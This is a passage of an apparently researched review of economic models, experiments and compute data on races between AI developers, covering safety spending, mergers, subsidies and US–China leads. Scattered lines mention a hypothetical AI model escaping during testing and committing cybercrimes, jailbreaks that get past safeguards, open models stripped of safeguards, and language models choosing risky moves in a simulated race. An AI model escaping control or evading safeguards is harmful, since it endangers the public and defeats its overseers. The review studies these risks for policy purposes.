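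Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it usually makes the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down because each expects the other to notice and respond if it speeds up. Real developers make decisions repeatedly, which is a reason to prefer this model once they have some understanding with each other about slowing down. Without such an understanding, learning that a rival is close could still lead a developer to cut its safety work. Fudenberg and Koh see their result as a reason to let outside evaluators follow internal development, which is one of the rules that developers in a close race could agree on.

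### Whether a follower gives up or gambles

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how the follower responds to falling behind. It may give up, because a firm with little chance of winning has little reason to keep paying for research. If it slows down, the leader can slow down too without losing ground. Fudenberg and Koh cite work on patent races by Fudenberg and three colleagues (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1987), which examined both this discouragement and the opposite case, leapfrogging, in which the follower overtakes the leader.

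If falling far behind discouraged followers, that would support the argument that a large lead makes room for safety. However, a follower that could overtake with a single discovery has a reason to stay in the race even when it is far behind. Patent races also differ from AI development because their research creates no shared risk of disaster. A follower in AI can try to catch up by cutting its safety work, which endangers the leader too.

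A follower that expects to lose can find such a gamble attractive because it has less to lose if the gamble fails. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews earlier tournament experiments. Participants often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the effect depended on the contest's rules and who was playing.

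*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level, and both then race unless they consider a catastrophe very bad. When one state is clearly ahead, the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Within a certain range, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.

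Here the leader's caution tempts the follower to take risks. The leader can respond by keeping part of its lead in reserve, so that a reckless follower still can't pass it, but this leaves less of the lead for safety work. A state that thinks defeat would be nearly as bad for it as a catastrophe will also take risks that a state with less to fear from losing would not. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The ranges it finds depend on the payoffs it assumes, so it shows that this pattern is possible but not how likely it is.

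Fudenberg and Koh mention *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models a race to implement a risky technology where waiting allows further learning. Delay is valuable in such a race, but whoever delays risks the other side acting first. A large lead reduces that risk for the leader, while the follower has no comparable protection.

### People in a simulated race

In the 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played companies competing for technological supremacy. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once, whatever the other player did:

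| Own choice | Payoff if the other chose Safe | Payoff if the other chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. Only the winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

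After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict how they would play.

The other player's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the main analysis, players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. The effect was weaker in a separate analysis testing willingness to gamble, where players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.3 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen it. That estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Askell and colleagues expected companies to react to each other in this way.

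The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After choosing Unsafe, however, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In simpler analyses that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses of position in advance.

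The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's habits. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so the leaders are often the players who take more risks. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Everyone in this experiment started level, so players gained any lead during the race. An experimenter could test how a lead affects caution by giving one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start and comparing how the two play.

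The rules made small leads extremely valuable. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent risk of losing everything even in the group with the highest maximum risk, and expected earnings rise to about 99 points. People's willingness to take this kind of risk isn't surprising, and their choices are weak evidence of how they would behave with a lead that no single move could overturn.

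The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that makes an AI race a public concern. A setback hurt only the winner, so a player who chose Unsafe put no one else at risk. The players were two people competing for a few pounds over about ten rounds, with no board, investors or safety staff to argue with them. Such a game can test whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts, and here the response to an opponent's risk-taking broadly fits the theory. But it can't show how much a real developer would cut its safety work for each month it fell behind.

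### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, with 60 records of play for each model. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. Individual people varied almost all the way from very cautious to very reckless, but most models each kept to their own narrow pattern.

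Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players using two of OpenAI's smaller models. Without any special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about equally often in both positions, 84 and 87 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that it was playing an executive with a strong taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. The researchers suspect that this reversal and the difficulty with the human data have the same cause, which is that a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front.

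It is unclear how well the seven models that played the game understood it, because the researchers tested comprehension only on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models may have done better.

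The instructions affected the models' choices far more than position in the race did. In the models tested with six levels of appetite for risk, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had made almost no difference. A company that used such models to help decide how fast to develop AI could therefore get a cautious or a reckless answer depending on how it described the decision-maker, regardless of whether the company was ahead or behind.

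## How the number of developers and their resources change safety spending

Most of the races described so far have two players, but at least six companies build AI models at or near the frontier. People who want a more concentrated industry may want fewer developers, or more money and compute for each developer. A merger does both. If five developers with 2 units of compute each merged, the result would be one developer with 10 units. If two of the five closed instead and nobody used their chips, three developers would remain with 2 units each. If a government gave each of the five another 2 units, there would still be five developers, each with 4 units.

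Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. Economists have since studied the number of developers separately from their resources. They mostly find that more developers make a race more dangerous, while more resources for each developer can raise or lower the risk.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

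In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the risk, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

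Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. The winner can expect −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI can expect −60. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it can expect −40. Two firms will therefore both race, although each would be better off if neither did.

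In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can invest in both speed and safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain, which is close to the argument for a well-resourced coalition.

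To apply this result, a government would have to know whether its industry had more or fewer developers than the critical number. It would also have to decide how much the date of AGI's arrival matters, because the risk in this result is only the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Even where extra resources reduce that risk, they leave less time to write laws or prepare in other ways.

The kind of developer matters as well as the number. According to UChicago Harris, a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome and encourage private firms to be more careful, even though it would add a competitor.

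### Adding developers without dividing their compute

Gan changes only the number of developers. Each has its own compute, which doesn't shrink when another joins, and none is ahead of the others. They race through the scenario described earlier, from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Each developer chooses a fixed research share. Safety research always gets 5 percent of compute, and customers get what remains after both. A developer can therefore be more careful only by going more slowly, which gives safety research more time.

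At the end, every surviving developer has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A catastrophe at any developer leaves all of them with nothing.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). He calls the reduction in H from one month's delay the value of a month, V. This is the reduction if every developer takes a month longer. If only one of N developers does, H falls by V/N. The developer that delays also gets paid later and is less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if

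V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of developers;
- r is the discount rate, the fraction of value that a developer loses by being paid a month later;
- κ measures how much being early matters, with each month of head start multiplying a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ;
- π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB).

The right-hand side is the developer's hurdle. The first part grows with N because each developer gets all the benefit of its own speed but ignores the danger to the others. The second part also grows with N because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from. Each additional rival also makes the prize a smaller share of the total, but this only partly offsets the increase.

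With three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A developer a year ahead has 2.5 times the odds of a rival. The hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule slowed everyone equally, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because someone would still win the prize and the rule would reflect the danger to all of them. A month's delay that cut the total danger by 0.05 would be well worth it to the three together, but each would refuse it on its own.

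| Developers | Hurdle per month | Research share | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but going from five to four changes nothing, because every developer spends all it can on research in both cases. With one developer, the formula reduces to r, the same hurdle as under a common rule. A coalition of every developer would therefore choose the slow pace in the last row.

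### How far to trust these figures

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's scenario, then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The model calculates the other rows from these values.

These results are sensitive to how much being first matters (κ). If κ were half as large, three developers would spend 8 percent of their compute on research and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent, which is slightly better than the result of removing one of the three. If κ were twice as large, they would spend 95 percent of their compute on research. A government that could reduce the reward for being first might therefore improve safety as much as a merger would.

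Gan also removes the two causes of racing one at a time. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, three developers would spend 0.33 percent on research, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. If speed still affected the prize but each developer fully accounted for the danger its own research created, they would spend 3.1 percent, with a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Either cause alone produces a research share far below 50 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39 percent if he removes it second.

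The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is high, so Gan repeats the exercise at 25 percent, again choosing κ so that three developers spend half their compute on research. The hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times at 75 percent. A common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest explains 44 percent of the difference, down from 65 percent, when Gan averages the two orders of removal.

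Gan reports results at this level only for three developers. If the prize stays the same size, his formula implies a hurdle of about 1.1 percent for two developers and 2.3 percent for four. More developers would still race harder, but there would be less risk for a merger to remove.

He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. At that level, three developers would spend more than half their compute on research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Each would want the prize sooner and would ignore the danger to the others.

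The main version of the model divides a fixed total danger among the developers, so adding a developer does not by itself increase the danger. This is hard to accept if every developer trains its own system and any of those systems could escape control. Gan therefore tries a version in which each developer contributes a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the total in the three-developer case.

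In this version, his formula has the hurdle rising from 7.5 percent for two developers to 8.3 for three, then falling to 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer has a smaller chance at the prize and may slow down a little. The total risk still rises with every developer from one to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places. Fewer developers are still safer on this assumption, but a merger that reduced the number from five to four would not make each of them more careful.

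In Gan's model, developers also keep all their compute when another joins. If four developers instead had to share the chips of three, each would have three quarters as many. Assuming that progress depends on the square root of research compute, each would advance at about 87 percent of its previous speed if it spent the same share of its compute on research. Splitting up an industry could therefore slow each developer down. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed and find that the industry as a whole still goes faster with more developers.

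### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that the number of developers stops mattering if every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. They would all work from the same knowledge and arrive together, so no developer could get ahead by speeding up, and speed would have no effect on the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems at once, so the developer would take account of all the danger its research added. The hurdle falls to r, and Gan finds that the average research share falls to 0.06 percent, as it would under a common rule.

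This is an ideal case, and Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of it. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, and with Gan's value of κ, a lead of three months would improve its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. A developer could also keep some research private, which would give it a reason to speed up again. Finally, foreign rivals could read whatever it published.

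Immediate publication is a serious problem for a coalition that wants to use its lead for safety, because it would give away any lead that came from better methods and leave only an advantage in compute. The members could share their findings only with one another, but they would then need to keep them secret.

Publication also has to be enforced, because a developer that expects the others to publish can gain by reading their work and holding back its own. Preventing this would require checking what each developer knows, which is harder than counting its chips.

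Releasing a finished model can also help people attack other models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of Meta's Llama. Because Meta had released the model itself, programmers could use it to develop attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of other companies' leading models. Developers could instead publish only their research findings, but these might help someone build a dangerous model.

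### Cheaper compute and subsidies

A government can also change how much compute developers have without changing how many of them there are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The two outputs are

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

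safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants that measure a developer's productivity. The exponents α and β describe how strongly each kind of work responds to compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. Its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so it becomes safer only if θ is less than α/β. If α and β are both one half, the threshold is θ = 1. A developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster would drop to 86 percent if θ were 2, and rise to 91 percent if θ were one half.

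Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. More expensive compute makes them safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if it is smaller. In this model, whether extra resources help or harm safety depends on how quickly systems become harder to make safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can do either, but in their model the effect depends on the number of firms.

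Nobody knows the value of θ for future systems. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. This suggests that safety could keep up with performance, but it is weak evidence about AI that can do research or try to escape human control. Jensen and colleagues also expect θ to be low where customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, such as a self-driving car that crashes.

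The results are different when a government makes compute cheaper for only one developer. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The other developers can then barely compete, so the subsidised one can use its cheap compute for safety. This supports the argument for a coalition far ahead, but also shows that a slight advantage may not be enough.

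The result assumes that the prize is the same however capable the winner's system is. Jensen and colleagues note that it does not strictly hold if developers also value performance for its own sake. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also has this incentive to keep increasing capability, because it earns more as it becomes more capable.

If a government can afford only a moderate subsidy, it has to choose who gets it. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other at raising performance, and test a subsidy that halves the price of compute for one of them. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, it is better to subsidize the stronger developer than the weaker one. A wider gap relieves the pressure on the stronger developer, while the weaker one would have spent little on safety anyway. But at the highest values of θ that they test, giving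 no subsidy is better than subsidizing either developer.

At low values of θ, both developers are willing to spend on safety, but helping the stronger one pushes the weaker one to cut corners. If either could cause a disaster, it is therefore better to help the weaker one. If only the winner could cause a disaster, it is better to help the stronger one unless θ is below −1, which means that safety becomes much easier as performance rises.

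A government that helps the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely. This often happens when the developers disagree only a little about how hard safety is. But if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner could cause a disaster, it is better to help the other.

The same can happen if one developer is more careful because it has more to lose from a disaster. If the careful developer gets a subsidy, it gets ahead, and its less careful rival cuts safety to keep up. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it has less need to cut safety, and the careful one won't cut its own safety work as much in response. Both developers still want to win in this model, so the result doesn't apply to a public project that cares only about safety.

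Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values and keeping the claims that held in every case they tried. They did not prove that the claims hold in general.

### Monopoly profits can pay for speed

Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can make developers neglect safety, and add that fewer developers are easier to monitor. But they also describe how concentration could make AI more dangerous by bringing dangerous systems sooner. A leading model is expensive to train and cheap to run, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average costs, and the market tends towards a few large companies. If these companies earn monopoly profits, they can afford bigger training runs than a larger number of companies with thin margins could. They may also have enough buying power to put pressure on chip suppliers and staff.

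A merged developer's speed depends on how it uses its extra compute. If three equal developers pooled their chips and kept a research share of 50 percent, they would advance about 1.7 times as fast, under the square-root assumption. They could instead keep their old speed with a research share of about 17 percent, which would free a third of their combined compute for safety research or customers.

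In Gan's model, a single developer would choose to go far more slowly than this, because its only reason to hurry is to be paid sooner. But his model leaves out the money that better AI systems earn along the way. A real company without rivals might still want to sell a better product every year, and its investors would probably expect it to. A merger gives a developer the resources to go faster as well as room to be careful, so the merger's effect on safety depends partly on who controls the merged developer and what they want.

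Vipra and Korinek also point out that a monopolist can neglect quality, including privacy safeguards, when customers have no alternative. Monopolists tend to charge more and sell less, which could reduce the harm if wide use of the product is dangerous. Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies while holding the leading ones to strict safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

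### When competition for customers makes AI safer

Competition can make developers more careful if customers notice accidents and can switch to another developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt other people. If an AI coding agent introduces a bug that brings down a customer's systems, the customer can cancel its contract and warn others. If a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, the victims may not be customers of the developer, so they would have no contract to cancel.

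In economic models, competition often encourages companies to prevent the first kind of accident. When products are close substitutes, a company can win customers by being safer than its rivals, and it may even spend more on safety than is worthwhile. A company whose customers have few alternatives can save money by taking less care. Competition encourages safety less if customers can't tell how safe a product is. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but in the models Trout reviews, it becomes less effective as competition increases.

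Customers put much less pressure on a developer to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people. The argument for a large lead is mainly about preventing these disasters, so better customer service from competing companies is little evidence against it.

More competitors can also reduce spending on safety research, because research costs about the same however many customers benefit. Suppose a safety method costs $20 million to develop and saves its developer $1 in expected damages per customer, in a market of 60 million customers. A single developer would save $60 million. If equal developers each did their own research, two would save $30 million each and three would break even. Four would save only $15 million each, less than the research costs, so none would do it. If developers can copy the method from one another, each has even less reason to pay for it. They could solve the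 problem by sharing the cost. Trout suggests that insurers could also fund the research, although he works for a company that insures AI. Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether concentration has this effect.

Competition can also lead companies to wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it first. The company that releases first gets more of the market, but it risks discovering in public that the product is dangerous. If being first is valuable enough, though, both release too early. They are more likely to do so when their systems are similar, as many AI systems are.

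When the danger is greater, each company may wait, hoping to learn from the other's release, and they then release later than would be best for their combined profits. When the danger is greater still, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. Waiting longer than is best for the companies may still be good for the public. If a catastrophe would do enough damage to society, the best outcome is usually for both to wait.

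A company in this model can withdraw a dangerous product after the first period and prevent any further harm. The results therefore apply better to faulty products than to an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

Choi and colleagues also consider a monopolist, which has no rival to beat but may still release its product too early. Suppose a catastrophe would do damage worth 100, of which the company would have to pay 10, and customers gain 2 for every 1 the company makes in profit. The company then bears a tenth of the harm but receives a third of the benefit, so it is too eager to release. If it had to pay a third of the damage, its choice of when to release would match the public interest.

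## How large the compute and capability leads are now

In late 2026 no American developer has a large lead over its nearest American rival. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only about six to nine months ahead. The best downloadable models are also months behind the best closed ones. An American coalition would therefore have more room for safety spending than any of its members alone, but less than one would expect from the compute ratio.

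### The leading American developers

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. This unit expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the H100's, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022.

| Developer | Central estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | OpenAI's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1 |
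| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.8 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.8 |

The estimated compute ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. If the central estimates are right and both used the same share of their compute for research, OpenAI could have moved about 9 percent of its research compute to safety before losing its lead over DeepMind.

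Anthropic has probably come closer to OpenAI since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year while OpenAI's is tripling. If their compute grew at the same rates, OpenAI would go from having 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic to having 1.1 times as much by the end of 2026.

Google has a large reserve of compute that these figures leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. DeepMind used about a third of Google's share, and the rest went to Google's other products and to cloud customers, including Anthropic. If Google gave its entire share to DeepMind, DeepMind would have nearly three times OpenAI's compute and could divert about 65 percent of its research compute to safety, but Google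 would have to give up a great deal of business.

Leads are also short when measured in time. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

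A company's lead can last longer than any one model's, because the company may replace its best model with a better one. Still, a lead of about three months is near the low end of the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes for a leading company.

### The United States and China: compute

Estimates of the compute ratio between the two countries vary mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign chips to the company that bought them. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives shares by the country where the chips ended up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

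| What the estimate counts | United States or rest of world | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70%, held by five US companies | Just over 5% | About 14 |
| Chips by location, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72%, in the US | About 10% | About 7 |
| Chips owned, smuggled or rented, spring 2026 (ChinaTalk) | About 17 million, in the rest of the world | 2.8 million | About 6 |

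ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for China is 1.8 to 4.8 million, which would put the ratio between 3 and 10. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated demand by adding up the AI work that Chinese companies do, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two compared results only after both had finished, though the second writer admits that they may both be wrong.

Rented compute is the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure. If the true figure were near the top, the American advantage would almost disappear.

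China is much further behind in making chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of product roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The analysis is probably the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which describes the gap as virtually impossible for Huawei to close. Epoch AI separately estimated less than 4 percent in 2026 and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

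Memory explains most of the 2028 figure. By then, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these give a ratio of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 percent of America's. This is lower partly because the American total includes other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's.

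These percentages cover one year's production, while the ratios in the table count chips accumulated over several years, including many that China bought from Nvidia. If China could no longer import or rent chips, the ratio of total compute would move towards the ratio of production, which is much larger.

Anthropic also writes that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls, citing only "one study". This is a forecast that depends on a policy change, not the present ratio, but its size is plausible. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth. Without these two sources, China would have about 55 percent of its present compute, and ChinaTalk's ratio of 6 would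 rise to about 11. The change would take time because smuggled chips already in China would keep working.

Individual data centres show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

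### The United States and China: time

Estimates of the time lead agree more closely. In early December 2026, Hindustan Times reported that Chinese developers had been around six months behind for some time. In November, Dan Wang had estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the gap was six to nine months and the compute ratio was roughly seven.

The capability gap has narrowed unevenly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' summer 2026 interview *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider said that after ChatGPT's release the gap was 18 months, then fell to nine, rose to 12, and fell again to about six. Part of this movement comes from release timing, since a single new model can change the gap by months.

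Most such figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the leader can wait before the follower catches up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the time the follower still needs is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research.

US government testing has also found a gap in safeguards. Anthropic reports that when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreaking method on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test didn't measure the model's capability, and Anthropic chose the example to support its case for a larger American lead. But the result suggests that at least one follower was spending less on this kind of safety.

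### Closed and openly released models

Many of the strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, so open models are about as far behind the frontier as China is. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the lag at three to six months and says it may grow to nine. Ahmed also reports an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

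Anthropic observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If they do, open models could fall further behind even while China keeps pace.

A compute ratio means little for open models, because their developers don't have to run them for everyone who uses them. Schneider points out that training a model takes far less compute than serving it to many customers. A Chinese company that is short of chips can train a strong model, release it and let American cloud companies run it.

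Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If a closed developer spends months preventing its model from helping with cyberattacks, attackers may only need to wait for an open model to reach the same level. A coalition far ahead of other closed developers would still face this limit, unless it could influence what others release.

### Why several times the compute buys only months

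If capability depended only on compute, a developer with R times its follower's compute would be ahead by

12 × ln(R) / ln(G) months

where G is the factor by which compute grows each year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With G at 4, a ratio of 7 would be worth about 17 months and a ratio of 10 about 20 months. The measured lead over China is less than half of either.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress calculation that explains part of the difference. In it, American developers have 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, which should put them 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers make up about half of that through distillation, leaving a lead of 6.5 months. The 16-fold advantage amounts to only 13 months because the calculation implies that the frontier advances as fast as it would if compute grew about 13-fold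 a year. Better methods probably account for much of that speed.

A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the follower can also target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that finding or creating good training data is a major part of AI research. Distillation produces such data automatically. The practice is often legitimate, and developers regularly use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

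OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation that broke their rules, and Anthropic says Chinese developers opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, how much a copier gains depends on how many answers it can collect and how much compute it has to train on them. A follower with very little compute therefore can't fully make up for that shortage through distillation. Outsiders can't easily check the American companies' accounts. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* is sceptical of how Anthropic presents an ordinary training method as a threat.

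Distillation may matter more now because developers spend more of their compute on the later stages of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, projects these stages will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. A follower can train on the finished model's answers without repeating all of that work.

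Followers can also save compute by copying methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists copying alongside distillation and inventing better methods. The saving can be large. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a follower that knows which experiments worked can skip many that failed. Anthropic argues, however, that finding new methods takes a lot of compute, so a follower can save time by copying but will struggle to get ahead.

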